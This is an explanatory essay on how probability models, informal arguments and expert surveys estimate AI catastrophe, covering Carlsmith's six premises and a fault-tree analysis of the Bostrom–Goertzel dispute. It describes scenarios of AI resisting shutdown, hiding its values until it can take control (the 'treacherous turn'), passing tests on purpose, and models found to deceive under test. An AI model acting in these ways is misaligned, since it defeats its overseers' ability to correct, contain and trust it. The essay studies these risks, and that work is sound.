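# Formal models, informal arguments and expert forecasts of AI catastrophe: what each can show, and why people still disagree

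## The three kinds of evidence and the disagreement they address

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. People who study or build these systems often summarize their view of the danger as a personal probability, which they call p(doom).

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts the probability below 0.01%. TechRadar, in *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, compared his estimate with the 99.999999% given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. On a podcast, Yampolskiy gave a slightly lower figure of 99.9% for the next 100 years, as Tangermann reported in *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance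 AI Will Destroy Humankind*. He argues that a system making a billion decisions a second for a century will eventually make a terrible one, however much money is spent on safety. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun was still not worried "at all" and attributed that year's incidents with runaway AI agents to bad system design.

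Most of the well-known figures lie between these two. Axios gathered several of them in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* in September 2026, after a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic brought the subject to a mass audience.

| Person | Probability | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none given | TechRadar |
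| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI catastrophe | none given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | 100 years | Tangermann |

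The rows differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. Amodei's wording includes outcomes short of extinction, and Hubinger's estimate covers ten years while Yampolskiy's covers a hundred. If the danger were the same in every decade, which neither Hubinger nor Yampolskiy has claimed, Hubinger's 10% per decade would compound to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a century, and Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a century would equal about 50% per decade. A good part of the gap between them could therefore come from the choice of period. Adjusting for the period or the outcome does not bring LeCun's figure close to theirs, because it is at least a thousand times smaller than Hubinger's.

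Even one person can give several different estimates. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Hinton said in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

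### Why observation has not settled it

Actuaries estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and a trial would be unsafe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic risks, which harm about a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers. They note that learning from failure is by definition impossible with existential risks. In a BBC interview quoted in the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

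Waiting does little to settle the disagreement, because survival is only weak evidence for the lower forecast and extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.01%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.99%. An observer who began by trusting them equally should then trust them about 47 to 53.

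Smaller incidents offer more evidence, but people interpret them differently. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), presented the hack as partly what people worried about AI had long predicted, a system doing something illegal in pursuit of a goal humans had set. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked, and that the sandboxes (closed environments for testing) were "leaky and horribly designed". An observation brings two people's views closer only if their theories gave it different odds beforehand, and here each side can say that its theory allowed for the event.

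Optimists also point to history. As the L.A. Times summarised their case, nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K bug all inspired doomsday scenarios that failed to come true, because people fixed problems as they appeared. This is an outside view, a forecast from how similar cases turned out, and it deserves some weight. But no one would be alive to list a scare that had ended in human extinction, so the record can only include those that didn't. Fixing problems as they appear also works only if the first serious failure leaves someone able to fix them, which is in dispute.

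### Arguments, models and elicited judgements

Because there is so little direct observation to rely on, people use three substitutes. The first is the informal argument, a chain of reasons in ordinary language whose steps a reader judges by their plausibility. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has compiled ten of these arguments with their counterarguments. The first on its list has three premises: humans will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, humans will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals. The conclusion is that AI will control the future, which will be bad for humanity in the long run. One counterargument is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, and they have not destroyed the world.

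Informal arguments of this kind can include almost any consideration, and a critic can challenge them step by step. They are much harder to combine. AI Impacts cautions that its ten arguments often do not rest on independent evidence or describe independent scenarios, so a reader who finds all ten moderately persuasive cannot simply add their force together. Informal arguments can also use terms too loosely. One of the ten infers large risks from AI's "large impacts", and the counterargument is that electricity has large impacts too.

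A formal model is a set of explicit variables and rules from which conclusions follow by calculation or proof. It may be a tree of probabilities, a theorem about idealised agents, a game between rival developers or an economic growth equation that includes a chance of extinction. In each case, two people who accept the same rules and enter the same numbers must get the same answer.

Expert elicitation collects people's probability judgements in a structured way, through a survey, a forecasting tournament or a moderated debate. It can produce estimates where no frequencies exist, but those estimates vary widely. In one survey of researchers, which Hanania discusses in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. It is also unclear how skilled respondents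 are at making these forecasts, because as far as AI Impacts knows, no group of experts or forecasters has shown that it can predict speculative events more than five years ahead.

In practice, the three kinds of evidence depend on one another. Someone turns the steps of an argument into variables, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did with six premises about power-seeking AI. Experts or forecasters then assign a probability to each step, and the model combines these into a total. If they find the total absurd, they can revise an input, decide that the argument left something out, or give up the intuition that made the total seem absurd. Consistency requires them to change something, but it doesn't determine what.

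This exchange can lead to the same evidence being counted twice. If the experts formed their opinions by reading the argument, their agreement with it is not separate evidence, and a model that combines the two can make one line of thought look like several that converge. Similarly, the lower of Hinton's two numbers already takes other people's estimates into account, so it is not independent of them.

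### Misalignment, orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Most of the arguments and models draw on a few common ideas, including misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals its designers did not intend, or behaves in unintended ways because of such goals. Grey and Segerie distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and the system may work exactly as designed.

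The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is meant to counter the reassuring thought that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself that it ought not to harm people. It is a claim about what is possible, not about how often real training methods produce harmful goals.

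Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal would tend to improve itself, protect its goal from alteration, protect itself from damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless designers counteract them. His example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so resisting being switched off serves its goal of winning, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

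Bostrom's list is much the same: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. LeCun has objected that superintelligent machines will have no built-in desire for self-preservation. Omohundro and Bostrom can accept this, because on their account the desire for self-preservation comes from wanting something else. LeCun can still reply that engineers decide what the machines want and can add limits, which neither thesis rules out.

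Together, the two theses explain why an AI system without any malice might still harm people as a means to some unrelated end, but they don't establish how probable this is. Estimating that also requires judging whether training produces systems with stable long-range goals, whether those goals come out wrong, and whether a bid for power would succeed. The instrumental convergence thesis is also incomplete, because "a wide range of goals" means little until someone specifies how to measure the range. Later theorems about optimal agents are attempts to fill this gap. Many specialists have never had to consider these questions. Of the 111 AI researchers and engineers whom Field surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence at least fairly well.

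### What a model can do

A very small model is enough to show what formality buys. Let *p* be the chance that developers build a misaligned system powerful enough to threaten everyone, and let *q* be the chance that people fail to contain such a system once it exists. If catastrophe requires both, the risk is

R = p × q.

Ruth believes that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, so her risk is 0.10, or 10%.

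We can use the formula to check whether a conclusion follows. If Ruth gives these two inputs and then says that the overall danger is about 1%, she has contradicted herself. We can check Yampolskiy's argument about accumulating errors in the same way. Suppose each decision carries an independent chance *e* of a grave error. The chance of at least one such error in *N* decisions is then 1 − (1 − *e*)^N. A billion decisions a second for 100 years makes *N* about 3 × 10¹⁸, so even an error rate of one in 10¹⁸ gives a chance of about 96%. Some grave error is therefore nearly certain under these assumptions, unless the error rate falls much lower still. To get from there to extinction, the argument needs a further premise, that a single error can kill everyone before people correct it. LeCun and the optimists reject that premise.

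A model can also show which input matters most. At Ruth's values, raising *p* by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the risk, while raising *q* by 0.1 adds 0.05. How far people differ over each input matters too. Suppose everyone in a group places *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, but their values for *q* run from 0.02 to 0.6. Varying *p* across that range with *q* held at 0.2 gives risks from 8% to 12%, while varying *q* with *p* held at 0.5 gives risks from 1% to 30%. The group would do better to study containment than to keep arguing about *p*.

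Prediction requires much more, because 10% is a good forecast only if the inputs are about right and the formula leaves out nothing important. The usual test is to compare a long run of forecasts with what happened, but no such run exists for AI catastrophe. So a model may be very good for exposing a contradiction or finding the input people disagree about, and still give no reason to believe its final estimate.

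### Inputs, structure and applicability

Tom accepts Ruth's formula and her value for *p*. He thinks people are much better at containment than she believes, so he enters 0.02 for *q*. His estimate of the risk is 1%, a tenth of hers, and the whole difference comes from *q*. This is a disagreement over parameters, the numbers that a model needs as inputs. Evidence about containment could in principle narrow it.

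A third person might accept both of Ruth's numbers but reject her formula. He might think she left out misuse, and add an independent 5% chance that someone destroys humanity with an AI-designed pathogen. The total then rises from 10% to 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. Or he might think she left out a step, because people could still regain control after containment fails. If they had a 30% chance of failing to do so, the total would fall from 10% to 3%. These are disagreements about structure, meaning which variables belong in the model and how they combine, so more careful estimates of *p* and *q* will not resolve them.

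Other people decline to use the formula at all. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, objects that nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to such an event. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. People can doubt the numbers whatever their level of alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, yet *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expressly does not vouch for the p(doom) figures in circulation as close to reality. It treats even 5% as ample reason to shut the field down.

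The line between structure and applicability is not always sharp. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. According to a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, Ruth's *p* is undefined rather than small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, called its dispute with them "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have left out the most important variable, which in their view may not refer to anything.

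A probability given without reasons may not show what kind of disagreement lies behind it. Tom's 0.02 might come from a close study of containment, or he might find the whole scenario silly and give a low number to be polite. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, which is different from having worked out that the chance is one in ten.

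The same questions therefore apply to a probability tree, a theorem, a game or a growth model. Does the formal version reveal a step that the informal argument left out? Which inputs drive the result, and where did they come from? When people reject the result, do they change a number, change the model's structure or deny that the model describes the world? If two people accept every variable and every rule, what still makes their answers differ?

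## Carlsmith's argument in six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-documented informal argument for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, divided the case for worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims were right. He discussed the reasons for and against the premises at length before assigning probabilities, and a dozen reviewers later published their responses.

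### The premises and the reasons for them

Carlsmith starts by distinguishing a malfunction from an opponent. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. A system that makes plans, and whose objectives conflict with what people want, could have reason to resist correction, because power helps with almost any objective. This is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to AI systems that people have built and released. His argument doesn't depend on earlier writers' assumptions that AI ability will jump suddenly or that one system will come to rule the world.

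Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand the world well enough to work out what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but does not qualify, because it models only the game.

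The table gives the six premises with Carlsmith's original probabilities. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the running product is the probability that every premise up to and including that row is true. The premises' short names come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), which argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support Carlsmith's argument.

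| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
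| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For the first premise, Carlsmith relied mostly on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' investigations. One colleague, Ajeya Cotra, used the human brain as a benchmark, extended current trends in machine learning, and estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at above 65%. Carlsmith thought a probability below 10% would be oddly confident, and he invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.

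The case for the second premise is that planning and strategic awareness are useful. Many tasks that people want to automate seem to require them, and they may also emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems can do the same work.

Carlsmith found the third premise harder to judge. In current machine learning, developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or fully understanding its objectives. A system with the wrong objectives may still pass every test, and one that plans ahead may pass on purpose so that its developers release it. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that never sought power in unintended ways, whatever the conditions. But the premise concerns only the conditions a system would meet in use,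 and he could imagine developers succeeding under those by training hard against visible power-seeking and limiting what the system can do.

If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to deploy unsafe systems and their rivals to feel pressure to follow. The threshold of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He stops at 65% partly because he expects "warning shots", early failures in which weaker systems lie, break out of a test environment or acquire resources without permission. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits that description on one reading, which LeCun rejects. Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough, because developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect. He also points to climate change, which governments have still not solved although scientists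 first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

The fifth premise takes a much larger step, from very costly damage to the permanent defeat of everyone. After a serious incident, governments might recall products or ban whole classes of system, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But a world that had already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage would be in a poor position to stop the systems responsible, and a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be hard to remove. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 40%.

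Carlsmith admits that he did not think much about the last premise. His definition of an existential catastrophe depends on the value of the futures still open to civilisation, so someone could accept that AI systems will take power but deny that this would be a catastrophe, if they expected those systems to create a good future. He does not count on intelligence alone to give them good values.

### From six probabilities to one

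Multiplying the six numbers gives 0.051, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and he leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. He asks readers to treat the figure as very tentative. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warns that the people he talks to most about these questions are friends and colleagues heavily selected for being worried.

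In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no reason and no new probabilities for the premises. Raising the probability of only one of possibility, incentives, power-seeking or catastrophe to 100% would have left the total below 8%. To reach 10% by changing one premise, he would have had to raise the probability of either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to about 78%. Otherwise, he must have raised his probabilities for several premises or given more weight to routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

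### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the draft. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, completed a form with instructions to read the report and then answer a list of questions, so the reviewers were judging a case they had just read. The foundation planned to pass on the answers to improve the next version.

The other named reviewers were four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace) and five people who have worked on AI or its risks (Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares). A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist reviewed the report anonymously. Few of the twelve were mainstream machine-learning researchers.

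Their totals were far apart. Thorstad's answers multiply out to 0.00002%, while Soares, later a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave more than 77%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the argument into a software model, puts the median of the reviewers' totals at 9.15%. It also fits a curve to their answers on each premise. The curves show that answers on possibility were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Answers on catastrophe clustered near 1, because even reviewers who disagreed about nearly everything else agreed that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be a disaster.

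That agreement was mostly limited to this group. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked nearly the same questions of 21 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Their median estimate for the catastrophe premise was only 40%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
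| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The superforecasters' 1% is their median probability that all six premises are true. Multiplying the six medians in their column gives only 0.2%, because the median for each premise may come from a different person.

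The table shows differences that a single total would mostly hide. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then cope with them. Tarsney's total is close to Carlsmith's, but he was more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures and less hopeful about recovering from them. He also gave more weight to the possibility that humans would have been wrong to withhold power from the AI systems.

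A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown and did not fill in the table, so *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows blanks for them. Soares merged the last three premises into one. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* did the same, because splitting them up did not help his intuitions. He added that a creative person could think of dozens of further conditions for catastrophe, each almost certainly true. If modesty stopped people from giving any of them more than 99%, ten such conditions would lower the estimate to about 90% of what it should be. Whether multiplying steps biases the answer in this way is disputed.

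### Where a sceptic and a worried reviewer part

The numbers help locate the disagreement between Thorstad and Soares, which is mostly about two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Soares gave a merged answer, so the two can't be compared directly on all six premises, but his total sets a minimum for each one. A product of probabilities cannot be larger than any of the numbers in it, so his total of above 77% means he must put every premise above 77%. That is at least 770 times Thorstad's answer on alignment difficulty and at least 154 times his answer on disempowerment. The other four premises together account for a factor of at most 23, while the two totals differ by a factor of more than three million.

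So nearly all of their disagreement concerns two premises: that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe, and that people could not stop a serious failure from growing into total defeat. If Thorstad became certain of both and kept his other four answers, his overall estimate would be 4.4%, close to Carlsmith's original one. They differ by more than 57 percentage points on incentives, but that changes the overall estimate by a factor of five at most.

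Readers have to go back to the arguments to judge whether 0.1% or 77% is the better estimate. Thorstad mainly complained that the report needed a more positive case for instrumental convergence and a clearer account of agentic planning. The second complaint suggests that part of the gap may come from people reading the premise differently. Carlsmith acknowledges that his wording is loose enough that two people who disagree may have different things in mind. On disempowerment, Aschenbrenner compared a misaligned AI to China, which he described as a misaligned, power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a vast military. He expected competition and correction to keep a misaligned AI in check, as they generally do with other misaligned agents. Someone who thinks that AI systems could copy themselves, or coordinate far better than people, will find the comparison less reassuring.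 The 40% and the 0.5% summarise judgements of this sort, and putting a number on a judgement doesn't change how well supported it is.

Multiplying the probabilities can still change a person's mind about their own view. One reviewer, whose answers came to 0.4%, was surprised and said he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. But Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' estimates had not changed his own view much, mainly because he did not find their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their skill on such distant questions.

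### An informal argument for low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a much more reassuring conclusion without assigning probabilities. They describe what they regard as the median outcome, in which AI changes society over decades and people stay in control. Of the six premises, they most clearly reject the ones about power-seeking and disempowerment. They also dispute much of the premise about alignment difficulty and part of the one about incentives, but they do not contest that total disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

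They begin with the speed of adoption. Developers may invent a method quickly, but turning it into useful products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly forty years passed before electricity showed up clearly in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

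None of this refutes the possibility premise. Carlsmith allowed until 2070, which leaves decades for slow adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They reject the idea of superintelligence, but an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some set of powerful tasks. They disagree with him more narrowly about those tasks, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion is one of the abilities on his list. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to the later premises, because it gives people time to notice and correct failures.

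Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement is about power. They describe two steps, in which greater capability leads to greater power and greater power leads to loss of control. They say people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step, and so try to ensure that a very powerful system will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the first step by giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring its behaviour, and fitting automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. The AI Futures Project disputes six of their theses, including the claim that such control is enough without alignment.

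Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to alignment difficulty is testing. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good reply to the fear of a machine that takes instructions too literally, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's worry about a system that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deceit. Their case on this premise therefore depends on detection keeping up with deception, and we can't learn from the history of electricity whether it will.

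Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have good reasons to be careful. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the self-driving industry in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Climate change, Carlsmith's example, went differently because the harm falls mostly on people other than those who cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media resembles climate change more than self-driving cars. When a car crashes, everyone can see whose product failed, but the harm from a recommendation algorithm is hard to trace. A company would escape the consequences Cruise faced if its AI's failure was gradual or well hidden. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although military strategy is one of the tasks by which Carlsmith defines advanced capability. Armed rivals have unusually strong reasons to deploy a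 system early.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then settled the question, but 2% was a reasonable number to use until they did. Carlsmith's 5% isn't based on comparable measurements, which is a good reason to distrust it but doesn't justify replacing it with zero.

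## A fault tree of the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel

Carlsmith's six premises form a single chain. Engineers use a more general tool, the fault tree, which can also show alternative routes to the same disaster. It starts from a failure, called the top event, and works backwards through the combinations of events and conditions that could produce it. Logic gates join each event to its causes. An AND gate requires every cause to occur, so the probabilities multiply, as in Carlsmith's argument. An OR gate requires only one. If the causes are independent, the probability is one minus the chance that none occurs. Ruth's *p* × *q* is an AND gate, and adding a separate danger from an AI-designed pathogen puts an OR gate above it.

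According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities. The method works well when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine can fail. Jackson and colleagues think it fits AI poorly without major changes, because a general-purpose system working in open-ended conditions can fail in ways nobody has listed.

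### The ASI-PATH model

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one family of AI disasters and called it ASI-PATH. In these scenarios people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Repeated improvement turns it into a superintelligence with enough of an advantage to take over the world, and it uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

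1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible (P₁).
2. Someone creates a seed AI and it improves itself (P₂).
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage (P₃).
4. Humans fail to give the AI safe goals (P₄).
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe (P₅).
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely (P₆).

Barrett and Baum assume, without committing to the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Carlsmith also separates loss of control from catastrophe, in his last two premises.

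Further down the tree, an OR gate joins the routes to a seed AI, which could come from a new design, a computer emulation of a human brain, or some other method. Emulation needs its own AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model.

Barrett and Baum wrote "AND/OR?" in places where they did not know whether the tree needed an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose developers can take safety measures before the AI starts improving itself and further measures while it does so, and each set has an independent 50% chance of failing. If either set is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the attempt fails only when both sets fail, a 25% chance. If both sets are necessary, the chance of failure is 75%. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in the tree, so this uncertainty about its structure was one of their main findings.

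### Three disputes and three parameters

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the tree to analyse a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom set out the case for worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Goertzel replied in two articles. Three of their disagreements matched conditions in the tree.

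They disagreed first about whether an AI could hide its values while it was still weaker than people. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI of middling intelligence realises that its values differ from those its makers want, and that they would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew. It behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Goertzel thought such an AI would give itself away, because keeping up a "web of lies" soon becomes very complicated and the people watching would still be cleverer. Baum and colleagues called this view the "sordid stumble", because the AI shows its bad values before it learns to conceal them. The answer affects P₃, since people who spot a dangerous AI early have a better chance of containing it.

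The second dispute, represented by P₄, was over how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argued that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values. Goertzel, drawing on the researcher Kaj Sotala, accepted that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but pointed out that AI systems were getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues add that nearly all humans have acceptable values but almost none could take over the world, so good values may be easier for an AI to acquire than the ability to take over. They concede that an AI's mind could differ too much from a human one for the comparison to hold.

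P₅ covers what happens to the AI's values afterwards. Bostrom expected an AI to protect its goals from change, as the instrumental convergence thesis implies. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on one set of values centred on joy, growth and choice. He thought these might be abstract enough to include value systems we would find abhorrent.

### The calculation

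Baum and colleagues set P₁, P₂ and P₆ to 1, because Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute did not concern them. They then chose a value for each man's position on each remaining parameter, and weighted the positions by how plausible they judged them to be. On P₃, for example, they gave Bostrom's position a value of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1, and Goertzel's a value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9, which produces 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51.

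| Parameter | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₃: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 11% |
| P₄: humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 50% |
| P₅: the AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 39% |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 | 100% |

Bostrom's position gives a 51% chance of catastrophe and Goertzel's gives 10%. The weighted mixture of the two gives 25%. Equal weights give almost the same result, 26%, because the authors' weights favor Goertzel on the first two disputes and Bostrom on the third, and these differences nearly cancel out.

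The last column comes from comparing the two products. Their ratio is the product of the ratios for the separate parameters: 1.2 × 2.25 × 1.9, or 5.13. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each dispute's share becomes visible:

0.182 + 0.811 + 0.642 = 1.635.

The middle term is about half of the sum, so on these inputs about half of the fivefold gap comes from the difficulty of giving an AI good values, and only a ninth comes from the treacherous turn.

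The treacherous turn accounts for only a ninth of the gap because Baum and colleagues put Bostrom and Goertzel just 0.1 apart on containment. They reasoned that containment depends on more than seeing through an AI's deception; it also depends on such things as how fast the AI improves. Carlsmith instead counts deception towards the difficulty of alignment. If Baum and colleagues had let deception affect P₄ as well, the treacherous turn would have accounted for more of the gap.

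They also based their weight of 0.9 for Goertzel on this point partly on the AI of 2017, which they described as nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has since found that several leading models deceive when a test gives them reason to, and often keep up the deception under questioning. Goertzel could reply that these models stumbled just as he predicted, since researchers caught them, but a deception that worked would not have appeared in the results. Even reversing the weights on P₃ would raise the total only from 25% to 29%.

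### Whose numbers they are

Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied any of the probabilities. Goertzel commented on a draft, but the inputs are the authors' interpretation of the two men's writings. The authors say that they chose the values with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that many could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also used a single number for each input, without modelling uncertainty about that number. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 51% as Bostrom's p(doom) or 10% as Goertzel's. Nor does the combined estimate of 25% match the 99.9% that Yampolskiy, one of the authors, later gave as his own. Asking the people in a dispute for their own probabilities avoids the problem of misattribution, and forecasters later tried this in a long debate between sceptics and worried participants.

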